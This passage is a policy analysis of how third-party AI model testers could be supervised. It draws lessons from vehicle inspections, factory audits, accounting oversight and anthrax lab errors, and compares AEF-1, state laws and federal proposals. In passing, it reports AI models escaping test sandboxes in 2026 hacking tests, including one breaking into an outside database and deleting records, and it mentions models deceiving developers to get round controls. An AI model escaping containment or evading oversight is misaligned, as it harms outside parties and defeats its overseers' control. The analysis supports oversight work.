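*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 garages and other facilities between 2007 and 2010. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points, or 0.09 after adjusting for the cars' model, age and mileage. Only 7% of cars failed, so each additional competitor meant that a garage passed about 1 in 100 of the cars it should have failed.

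The main weakness is that the researchers saw only whether a car passed, so they had to infer leniency from the pattern of passes. Garages also don't choose their locations at random, and a busy street may differ from a quiet one in ways that affect the cars. Bennett and colleagues therefore looked for cases where competition should have no effect. Some facilities tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and had no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of garages nearby. Competition also did not raise pass rates for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages.

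The most convincing comparison is between older and newer cars. A mechanic can erase a car's stored faults by disconnecting the battery, but the car's computer then shows that some of its self-checks are incomplete. The test allowed two incomplete checks in cars from model years 1996 to 2000 and only one in newer cars, so the older cars were easier to pass fraudulently. An additional competitor raised the pass rate for the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the newer ones. A garage's location does not easily explain that difference.

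Competition accounts for only part of the problem. Bennett and colleagues cite earlier studies from California, Mexico and New York, which estimated that garages fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed. Most of these studies examined an older type of test that is easier to cheat, but a garage with no rivals nearby may well have been lenient too.

In 2010, the state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover inspections of the garages, with at least one at every facility. These inspections and customers' complaints led it to revoke 66 licences and suspend 109. So the leniency in this study arose among licensed testers who knew an inspector would visit. One visit a year is probably too few when the average garage tests about 600 cars in that time, and a test that looks honest in front of an inspector is weak evidence about the others.

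In the study, New York's inspection fee was fixed and did not depend on the result, but the car owner still chose the garage, and the garages competed on leniency instead of price. The fixed fees proposed for AI testers would probably work better if somebody other than the developer chose the tester. Test design can also limit cheating. If a tester must publish its tasks and scoring rules before it sees the model, it will have less room to adjust the result, just as mechanics had less room with newer cars.

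A New York driver could often walk to another garage, while an AI developer may find only a few organisations able to test for a given danger, which makes shopping around harder. But a garage that fails a car risks losing one customer out of hundreds, while an AI tester that displeases a developer may lose a large part of its income. The study can't show which effect is stronger. Its results do suggest watching new testing firms closely. Garages in their first year had slightly lower pass rates than established ones when they had no rivals nearby, but their pass rates rose much faster as the number of rivals increased.

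Undercover inspections may be more useful in AI than the pass rates. In Salt Lake City in 2001, an undercover programme caught nearly 10% of garages testing one car in place of another. An oversight body could similarly give AI testers a model with a planted flaw. This would partly solve the problem of the missing true value, because the body would know what the testers should find. A developer would have to build the model, and a tester who recognised the exercise might work harder than usual. A planted flaw may also be easier to find than one that developed naturally.

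### Factory audits

Large clothing and electronics companies hire auditors to inspect working conditions at their suppliers' factories. The auditors check each factory against a list of requirements, on matters such as child labour and fire exits, and record each violation. In 2012, auditors certified a factory in Pakistan a few weeks before a fire killed hundreds of workers there. Locked emergency exits and barred windows, which the certification standard prohibited, had trapped some of the workers.

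*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied nearly 17,000 audits of nearly 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries, all conducted by one large auditing company. The auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when the team included someone who had audited the same factory before, when the team had less experience or training, or when all its members were men.

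Nobody back-checked these factories, so the study can't show how many violations the auditors missed. Some differences in the number of violations found may reflect real differences in the factories. A supplier that pays for its own audit may be better run than one whose customer insists on an audit, and a factory may have fixed the problems found on the first visit before the second. There is less reason to expect factories to be safer when a less trained team inspects them, so the fewer violations found by those teams probably reflect the auditors. The figures also come from a single auditing company, and others may train or assign their staff differently.

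Despite these doubts, the study suggests a problem that research on fees can't address. Short and colleagues argue that returning auditors tend to look where they looked last time and may come to see things as the factory's managers do. This can happen to honest auditors, and paying them from a public fund would not prevent it. Embedded AI testers seem quite exposed to this problem because they spend weeks with the developer's staff and hope to be invited back.

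The usual remedy is to rotate auditors, but rotation has greater drawbacks in AI testing than in a garment factory. METR's staff found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring after three weeks inside the company, and a new team would have to learn the same systems from the beginning. Adding one newcomer to a returning team may not be enough, because teams in the study found fewer violations when they included even one returning auditor. It might be better to keep the experienced team and have a separate team repeat a small part of its work without reading its conclusions first.

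Factory audits also depend on a list of known violations, and AI testers have no complete list of what could be wrong with a model. They do have lists of precautions they are supposed to take, such as Anthropic's practices for hacking tests. An inspector could check testers against such a list, much as an auditor checks fire exits, provided the inspector tests the precautions directly.

### Inspecting the auditors

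American companies still choose and pay their own auditors, but the auditors of listed companies now have outside oversight. After a series of accounting scandals, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put them under a private non-profit corporation, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). According to Duflo and colleagues, it determines who can perform audits, conducts investigations and sets fines. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission also recommended making companies change auditors regularly, but that proposal did not pass.

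The board's inspectors examine the files from some of a firm's past audits to see whether the auditors gathered enough evidence for their opinion. Foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States fall under the same rules, but for years some governments refused to let the inspectors in. Phillip Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (2016) compared foreign auditors the board could inspect with those it could not. It found that auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report serious weaknesses in its financial controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings.

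Countries weren't assigned to the two groups at random, and those that refuse foreign inspectors may differ from the others in their courts, companies and accounting traditions. More warnings don't always mean better audits, since an auditor who fears an inspector may warn about healthy companies to be safe. But the results on all three measures are consistent, and suggest that inspection can improve reporting even when the client still pays the auditor.

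This approach avoids much of the difficulty of establishing true values. An inspector can judge from an audit file whether the auditor did the work that its conclusion required, without knowing what the company was really worth. An inspector of AI testers could likewise ask whether the tester checked the sandbox, ran the number of attempts it reported, investigated odd results and included its unfavourable findings. These checks don't require agreement about how dangerous the model was.

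Inspection requires complete files and people who can understand them. Accountants work to detailed standards and keep records for inspectors, while AI testers may have to delete sensitive material when a contract ends. An inspector would also need access to the developer's secrets, which adds one more person who could leak them. There are so few testers that one inspection team could probably cover them all, but the inspectors and testers would soon know each other well. Researchers would also have trouble repeating Lamoreaux's comparison with only a handful of organisations on each side.

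### Anthrax that was supposed to be dead

Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens resemble AI testers in a different way, because the main worry with both is what might escape. In the United States, they must register with the Federal Select Agent Program, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run together. Registration involves security checks on staff and inspections of the premises, and laboratories must report any theft, loss or release.

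In June 2014, one of the CDC's own laboratories in Atlanta sent anthrax samples to other laboratories on its campus that were not equipped for live anthrax. Its staff believed they had killed the bacteria, because a sample had shown no growth after 24 hours. About a week later, they noticed growth on a plate that was still in the incubator. Dozens of employees may have been exposed, although none fell ill.

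A larger case followed in May 2015, when a private laboratory in Maryland grew anthrax from a supposedly dead sample. The sample came from Dugway Proving Ground, an army site in Utah that used radiation to kill the spores. A Defense Department review found that Dugway had been shipping live anthrax for years, to more than 80 laboratories. Dugway's own tests after irradiation had failed to detect the surviving spores.

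Both sites were registered and had highly qualified staff. Authorisation allowed them to hold the bacteria, but it couldn't ensure that one particular step worked each time. As far as is known, nobody at either site sent out live anthrax on purpose, but the check they carried out was too weak. A simple connection test could mislead an AI tester in the same way, because it might miss a route like the one Mythos 5 found.

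The duty to report releases was of little use while Dugway believed it had nothing to report. The problem was discovered because a recipient tested a sample. The authorities could then work out who else had received the material and warn them. An AI tester's clients are in a similar position to those recipients. They can check the environment before their model runs in it, and if one finds a fault, the others need to hear about it.

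The comparison has limits. A model that gets online can reach thousands of strangers within hours, so the consequences are harder to trace than those of a vial sent to a known address. A check that is adequate for bacteria may also be inadequate for a model that is searching for weaknesses. But containment is one part of AI testing where a true value exists. A sandbox either can or can't reach the internet, just as a sample either grows or doesn't, so a second person can repeat the check and find out whether the first one got it right.

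## What standards and laws require of testers

No AI law in the United States or the European Union appears to give testers duties like the ones American laboratories have when they handle anthrax. Lawmakers and testers have so far written rules mainly about independence, competence and access. Rules for running a dangerous test safely are mostly private, like Anthropic's list for its partners, or voluntary, like the practices three American agencies issued in October 2026.

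### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, the testers' industry group, produced the first version of AEF-1 in 2025. The standard sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. As Adan and colleagues summarise them, the tester must be able to put open-ended queries to the model and should ideally be able to examine its internals. It also needs enough computing power to repeat and adapt its tests, enough time to be thorough, and control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of results. Most of these conditions depend on the developer. SecureBio helped write the standard but got only four days with OpenAI's Astra.

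*SecureBio's Principles and Practices for Model Assessment* clarifies what AEF-1 requires of testers by explaining how SecureBio applies the standard. SecureBio discloses whether anyone funded an assessment, takes no money that depends on the results and lets no developer control its research. In its reports, it names the model versions it could use and says when its access was too limited. The developer sees each report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but can't have unfavourable results removed. If SecureBio redacts something, it says whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions.

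According to Kalkar and colleagues, AEF-1 also includes a rule that people should not take part in evaluating a company if they or their immediate family hold direct equity in it. The rule covers the whole team, not just the lead evaluator, although "direct" equity probably excludes shares held through a fund.

None of these three accounts mentions isolation, permitted targets, live monitoring or stopping rules. AEF-1's closest provision to a rule on safe conduct seems to be its protection of sensitive information, under which SecureBio withholds dangerous biological details from its reports. A tester could apparently meet the whole standard and still run a hacking test on an open network. SecureBio has added its own practices, including a right to change or decline an evaluation if protections against harmful use of its tests are inadequate. This right is closer to a safety condition, but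 other forum members don't have to adopt it.

Guidance from governments has the same gap. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises third-party evaluators on behalf of ten members, including the United States, Britain and the EU. It excludes red-teaming and tests of agents, so it doesn't cover how to configure sandboxes. The network issued it in July 2026, the same month that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their first incidents.

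General security certificates fill part of the gap. METR (2026) holds a SOC 2 Type I certification, issued under a scheme for auditing how organisations protect the data they hold. Its controls include strong authentication, isolated networks, barriers around sensitive information and monitoring for intruders. But a Type I report covers only the design of such controls on a given date, so a Type II report is needed to check whether staff followed them over the following months. Controls that protect METR's files from intruders also don't necessarily keep a model inside its sandbox.

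### The laws compared

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. From 2028, developers of the largest models must hire an independent auditor every year if they have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

The other states have made testing voluntary. California passed two laws in September 2026, according to Kalkar and colleagues, whose overview runs to October. Under SB 813, an organisation can become an IVO by showing the state's Government Operations Agency "expertise, independence, and documented methods", but no developer has to use one. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the same agency by 2029. Connecticut's HB 5222, passed in May, starts a pilot with up to five IVOs, which will assess AI systems against the state's risk standards. Virginia has only commissioned a study. A bill in Ohio would let the state withdraw the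 licence of an IVO that lost its independence or whose methods became obsolete.

The EU AI Act doesn't explicitly call for audits of companies' evaluation procedures, according to Fortune (2026). The code of practice that accompanies it expects developers whose models could pose "systemic risks" to give external evaluators free access. The Future of Life Institute (2026) reports that draft rules for evaluations under the European Commission's own powers would go further, opening up model weights, hosting infrastructure and every level of access that the developer's employees have. An evaluator with that much access could leak far more than one who can only send queries, so the security rules for evaluators should become stricter at the same time.

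A dash in the comparison below means that these summaries of the California, Connecticut and EU rules don't address the point, though the full texts may.

| Law | Independence | Security | Conduct during tests | Who supervises the tester | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | No financial interest between auditor and developer; payment can't depend on results | Whatever protocols the developer imposes | Accepted auditing standards; no rule on containment | No dedicated body | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones; no separate penalty for auditors known |
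| California SB 813 | Condition of IVO status | — | Documented methods | Government Operations Agency grants IVO status | — |
| California AB 1405 | — | — | — | Government Operations Agency keeps the register | — |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | — | — | State risk standards for the systems assessed | Department of Consumer Protection approves IVOs | — |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Evaluators come from outside the developer | — | — | — | — |

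The Illinois penalties come from a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft, which adds that only the state's Attorney General can enforce them.

These texts show duties and gaps, but not whether people comply. The first Illinois audits aren't due until 2028 and the Californian register until 2029, so there is hardly any record of compliance yet. That record will have to come from inspections, penalties and court cases.

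### The Illinois audit in detail

The auditor in Illinois checks whether the developer has complied with the Act, including whether it has followed its own published safety framework, but doesn't have to test a model. The rules for auditors therefore wouldn't cover a firm like Irregular, which runs hacking tests, unless a developer also hired it for the audit. For other outside tests, the developer only has to summarise how much third-party evaluators took part.

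The independence rule is strict about ownership but unclear about business ties. It bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a "financial interest" in the other, but the Act's definitions don't cover that phrase. Courts or the Attorney General may have to decide whether Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic counts. The audit report must list the conflicts of interest of every individual involved, and the lead auditor must sign to certify the results. This disclosure requirement is weaker than the AEF-1 rule, because a team member who owned shares could disclose them and keep working on the audit.

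The developer still chooses and pays the auditor. It may also restrict how the auditor takes notes, copies documents and keeps material, or require the review to take place at its own premises. These are sensible precautions against leaks, but Charnock and colleagues warn that too much control over an evaluator's notes and records can undermine the independence of an assessment. The auditor could also have nothing to show an inspector who later asks how it reached its conclusions.

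State officials can't easily check what the developer has removed from the report. The developer sends them a redacted copy, and the Act also lets it redact the version that officials can request. The developer must describe and justify its redactions as far as secrecy allows, and must keep the full report while a model is deployed and for five years afterward. A court could presumably order the developer to produce the full report.

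The Act could still regulate testers' conduct indirectly. Each large developer must publish and comply with a framework that includes how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. If a developer's framework said that every outside tester must verify its sandbox before a run, that promise would be enforceable, and the yearly auditor would have to check it. The developer would risk the penalty, so it would have a reason to put the same duty in its contracts with testers. But developers don't have to make such a promise.

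### Federal proposals

Two proposals in Congress would make outside assessments compulsory nationwide. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would have the federal testing centre now called CAISSI license IVOs to audit the most advanced models twice a year. It would also override some state laws and give IVOs immunity from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July, would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by an IVO licensed through the Commerce Department. Both focus on catastrophic risks. Kalkar and colleagues list neither as enacted.

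CAISSI would be an awkward choice of licensing authority because it tests models itself. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a body overseeing testers should not also carry out evaluations, because doing both creates a conflict of interest.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so a company that signed it would not break the law by hiring an auditor that defers to its clients. Kalkar and colleagues fear that this kind of self-regulation will make independent verification organizations (IVOs) less credible.

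### An oversight body

Both of the main proposals for supervising testers are modelled on the PCAOB, the American board that inspects auditors of listed companies. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors". The government would have final approval of its standards, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public reviews of audit quality, which could start before any law passes. Brundage's institute, AVERI, endorsed the bill that became SB 315, according to MINT Research, and would probably gain influence if auditing became compulsory.

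Kalkar and colleagues describe the inspections in more detail. Before granting IVO status, the oversight body, or a trusted third party working for it, would check the organisation's physical security and cybersecurity and the suitability of its staff. Later it would review a mix of randomly chosen engagements, high-stakes ones and those that had drawn credible complaints. Each review would end with the work accepted, accepted with corrections, or found materially deficient. An IVO would have to redo unsupported work at its own expense. After serious or repeated failures, it would get no new assignments and could lose its status. It could also lose its status for mishandling a company's secrets.

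This would catch some faults that a licence alone misses. Kalkar and colleagues don't list containment among the things to inspect, but their scheme could include it with little change. Every IVO would record a plan of its questions, methods and evidence before it began testing, and would be paid only if it followed the plan or justified its changes. If the plan also listed the permitted targets, the escape attempt and the connection test for each run, an IVO that skipped one of them could lose its fee.

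The two proposals differ in what outsiders would examine. Brundage and colleagues would audit the most advanced developers as whole organisations, including models that those developers use only internally. Kalkar and colleagues would limit each finding to a particular version of a system in a particular use, and would not treat it as a verdict on the developer. They also want IVOs to serve the schools, employers and other organisations that use AI. The whole-company approach seems more useful for the hazards of testing, because the Hugging Face attack began inside OpenAI before any customer could have used the model. Kalkar and colleagues' approach is better at finding harms that appear only when people use a system, such as a hiring tool that rejects the wrong applicants.

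They also differ on how independent of government the oversight body should be. Brundage and colleagues rely on government approval to make the body's standards legitimate. Kalkar and colleagues would accept a private body and think it may be wise to insulate it from political shifts and government salary caps. They cite ABET, a non-profit that accredits American engineering degrees using published criteria and expert review. But ABET doesn't supervise anyone who holds a model capable of breaking into computers. A private body supervising AI testers would probably need some legal power to enter their premises and demand their logs.

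### Separating payment from choice

The sharpest difference is over who chooses and pays the testers. Brundage and colleagues would make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient auditor, while Kalkar and colleagues would not let developers choose at all. Companies would have to pay fees, scaled to their size and the complexity of the work, into a common fund, and a separately governed administrator would choose and pay the testers. Kalkar and colleagues compare this arrangement with the fees that American drug companies have paid since 1992 for government review of their products.

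Testers would bid by submitting plans. The administrator would first reject any that fell short on method, security or staffing, and compare prices only among the rest. An independently selected committee with fixed terms would oversee the assignments. A developer could object to a tester over a documented conflict of interest or a gap in the tester's qualifications, but could not pick a replacement. Payment would follow agreed milestones. A tester would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures, which avoids the problem with bounties in Bova and colleagues' model. Kalkar and colleagues would also bar IVOs from selling advice or repairs to companies they evaluate, a rule that would apply to both Accenture's consulting and Goodfire's help with training.

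An article in Tech Policy Press proposes a voluntary version, an AI Assessment Fund that leading developers would agree to pay into. The Frontier Model Forum would bring the founding members together and provide the first money. This could start much sooner because it needs no legislation. But the forum represents the developers under assessment, and a company could presumably stop contributing after an unwelcome report. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, has a similar weakness. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board, but the board still relies on Meta for further payments.

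Central payment and random assignment worked well together in Gujarat. Under a bidding system, testers would still compete to some extent. They would also want to please whoever awards the contracts, but in Kalkar and colleagues' scheme that would be someone who doesn't sell AI models.

### Arbitration and second opinions

Even a tester not chosen by the developer can fail if the developer withholds evidence. Under Kalkar and colleagues' scheme, a developer that objected to a request would have to propose an alternative. If the two sides couldn't agree, a neutral arbitration authority would make a decision binding on both. The EU Digital Services Act's rules on researchers' access to data are a partial precedent. Researchers must show that the data and the time they ask for are necessary and proportionate, and companies may ask for changes and offer other data.

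The arbitrator may not always get the evidence from the developer. The tester could then report "insufficient evidence" as a valid outcome. A developer would gain less by withholding an incriminating log, because its absence would be on the record. This only works if customers and regulators treat such a report as a bad sign, and a hurried reader could easily take it to mean that the tester found nothing wrong.

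Disputes about the findings themselves would go to a different tester, or a group of them, with no part in the original work. Kalkar and colleagues adapt this from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which can make a bank pay for a review by an independent "skilled person". A protected part of the fund would pay for second opinions, repeat tests and responses to incidents, and neither the companies nor the first tester could veto them. The same money could pay for routine back-checks. Second opinions prompted only by complaints will rarely catch an overly lenient report, because the developer has no reason to complain about it.

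### Liability and insurance

The immunity in the draft Great American AI Act would protect testers in the situations that have caused trouble so far. There is no public evidence of wilful misconduct by a tester in the 2026 hacking incidents. So if the act had been in force and had covered those tests, a company whose database was damaged by a model would probably have had no claim against the tester, no matter how carelessly the tester had set up the test.

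There is a reasonable case for giving testers some legal protection. A developer could ruin a small non-profit by suing it over an unfavourable report, and Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe models already risk legal threats. But narrower protection would be enough. Brundage and colleagues propose safe harbours for good-faith research and auditing that apply only if the auditor follows established best practices, and that avoid "a liability gap". A law could, for example, stop developers from suing over honest findings but still let outsiders sue testers over damage to their systems. Testers would then have a financial reason to consider that harm, which a contract can leave out.

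Liability has little effect on a tester that can't pay. Insurance could help, but existing proposals concern cover for others, not for testers. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide whether insurers may exclude AI risks, and to require AI companies that sell to the state to have explicit cover. Kalkar and colleagues expect insurers to read IVO reports when they decide on what terms to cover AI systems. Requiring testers to carry insurance would give victims somebody to claim from, and would give the insurer its own reason to ask for proof that the sandbox was closed. But insurers have few past claims to use in setting premiums, so they might charge a great deal or refuse to cover testers.

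Connecticut, by contrast, uses liability to reward companies for using a tester. A company that has passed verification can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases. This may persuade more companies to volunteer, but it also gives them more reason to want a lenient report, so the state will have to watch its five IVOs more closely.

### Incident reports and whistleblowers

Illinois requires developers, but not testers, to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has happened, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Sources differ on when the requirement starts. Carahsoft gives January 2027, while the local outlet Rewind 93.5 reported that lawmakers had moved the bill's effective date to 2028.

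The definition would not have covered most or all of the summer's incidents at Irregular and UK AISI. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model's deception of its developer to get round controls can also qualify, but only if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour. Breaking into a stranger's database and deleting records would meet none of these conditions. The voluntary American practices of October are much broader here, since they cover near-misses and have operators tell affected outsiders.

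A better rule for testing would have a lower threshold and bind testers as well as developers. The tester can often see first that a model has left its scope, but Illinois's 72-hour reporting period begins only when the developer learns of it, so the incident may go unreported if the tester says nothing.

SB 315 also requires large developers to set up protections for employees who raise safety concerns, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats. The Act defines a "covered employee" as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Since the duty rests on developers, an engineer at a testing firm who knew that a network was open probably couldn't rely on these protections. That engineer could still use the channel for members of the public to report incidents, but the state can choose whether to review those reports, while it must review reports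 from developers.

### Objections to supervising testers

Strict rules could exclude people the field needs. A ban on holding shares, for example, would most affect former employees of AI companies, who know the systems best. Kalkar and colleagues concede that neither the criteria nor the institutions for certifying AI evaluators exist yet. They propose phasing the requirements in, approving testers for particular kinds of work and letting specialists team up under one accountable lead. Many safety conditions can be checked without rare expertise. Any competent network engineer can check whether a sandbox is closed, without knowing much about language models.

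Small testers might also struggle with the cost. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that a small firm could show detailed protocols and conflict-of-interest declarations instead of employing a compliance department. This lighter requirement is reasonable for paperwork but not for containment, because a model can do as much damage from a three-person firm as from a large one. The fund could pay for inspected test environments that small testers share. These would need especially careful checks, since one faulty environment at Irregular affected several developers.

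The companies or the testers could gain influence over the oversight body. Rewind 93.5 reported that amendments to SB 315 addressed concerns from Anthropic, among others, by clarifying auditors' qualifications and the protection of proprietary information. This shows how early regulated companies can shape the rules, though there was nothing improper in it and Anthropic may well have improved the bill. Kalkar and colleagues would let companies give technical advice but not vote on assignments, and would have a public body approve the fund's budget. These safeguards do less to counter the outlook that testers and developers often share, so some of the oversight body's members should come from fields such as forensic science and nuclear safety, which Kalkar and colleagues cite for their experience of checking experts' methods.

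Speed is the hardest problem. At the current pace of releases, an audit every six months would happen only once for about every three models. Bidding, objections and arbitration could easily take longer than the few days testers now get. An administrator could shorten this by approving a pool of testers in advance and drawing from it when a model is ready. Brundage and colleagues suggest combining periodic deep assessments with reviews triggered by a release or an incident, and with automated monitoring in between. If an urgent danger appeared, a tester could start under standing terms while the arbitrator considered its request for more access. An emergency procedure should still include the containment check, because an escape is probably most likely when an unusually capable model is tested in a hurry.
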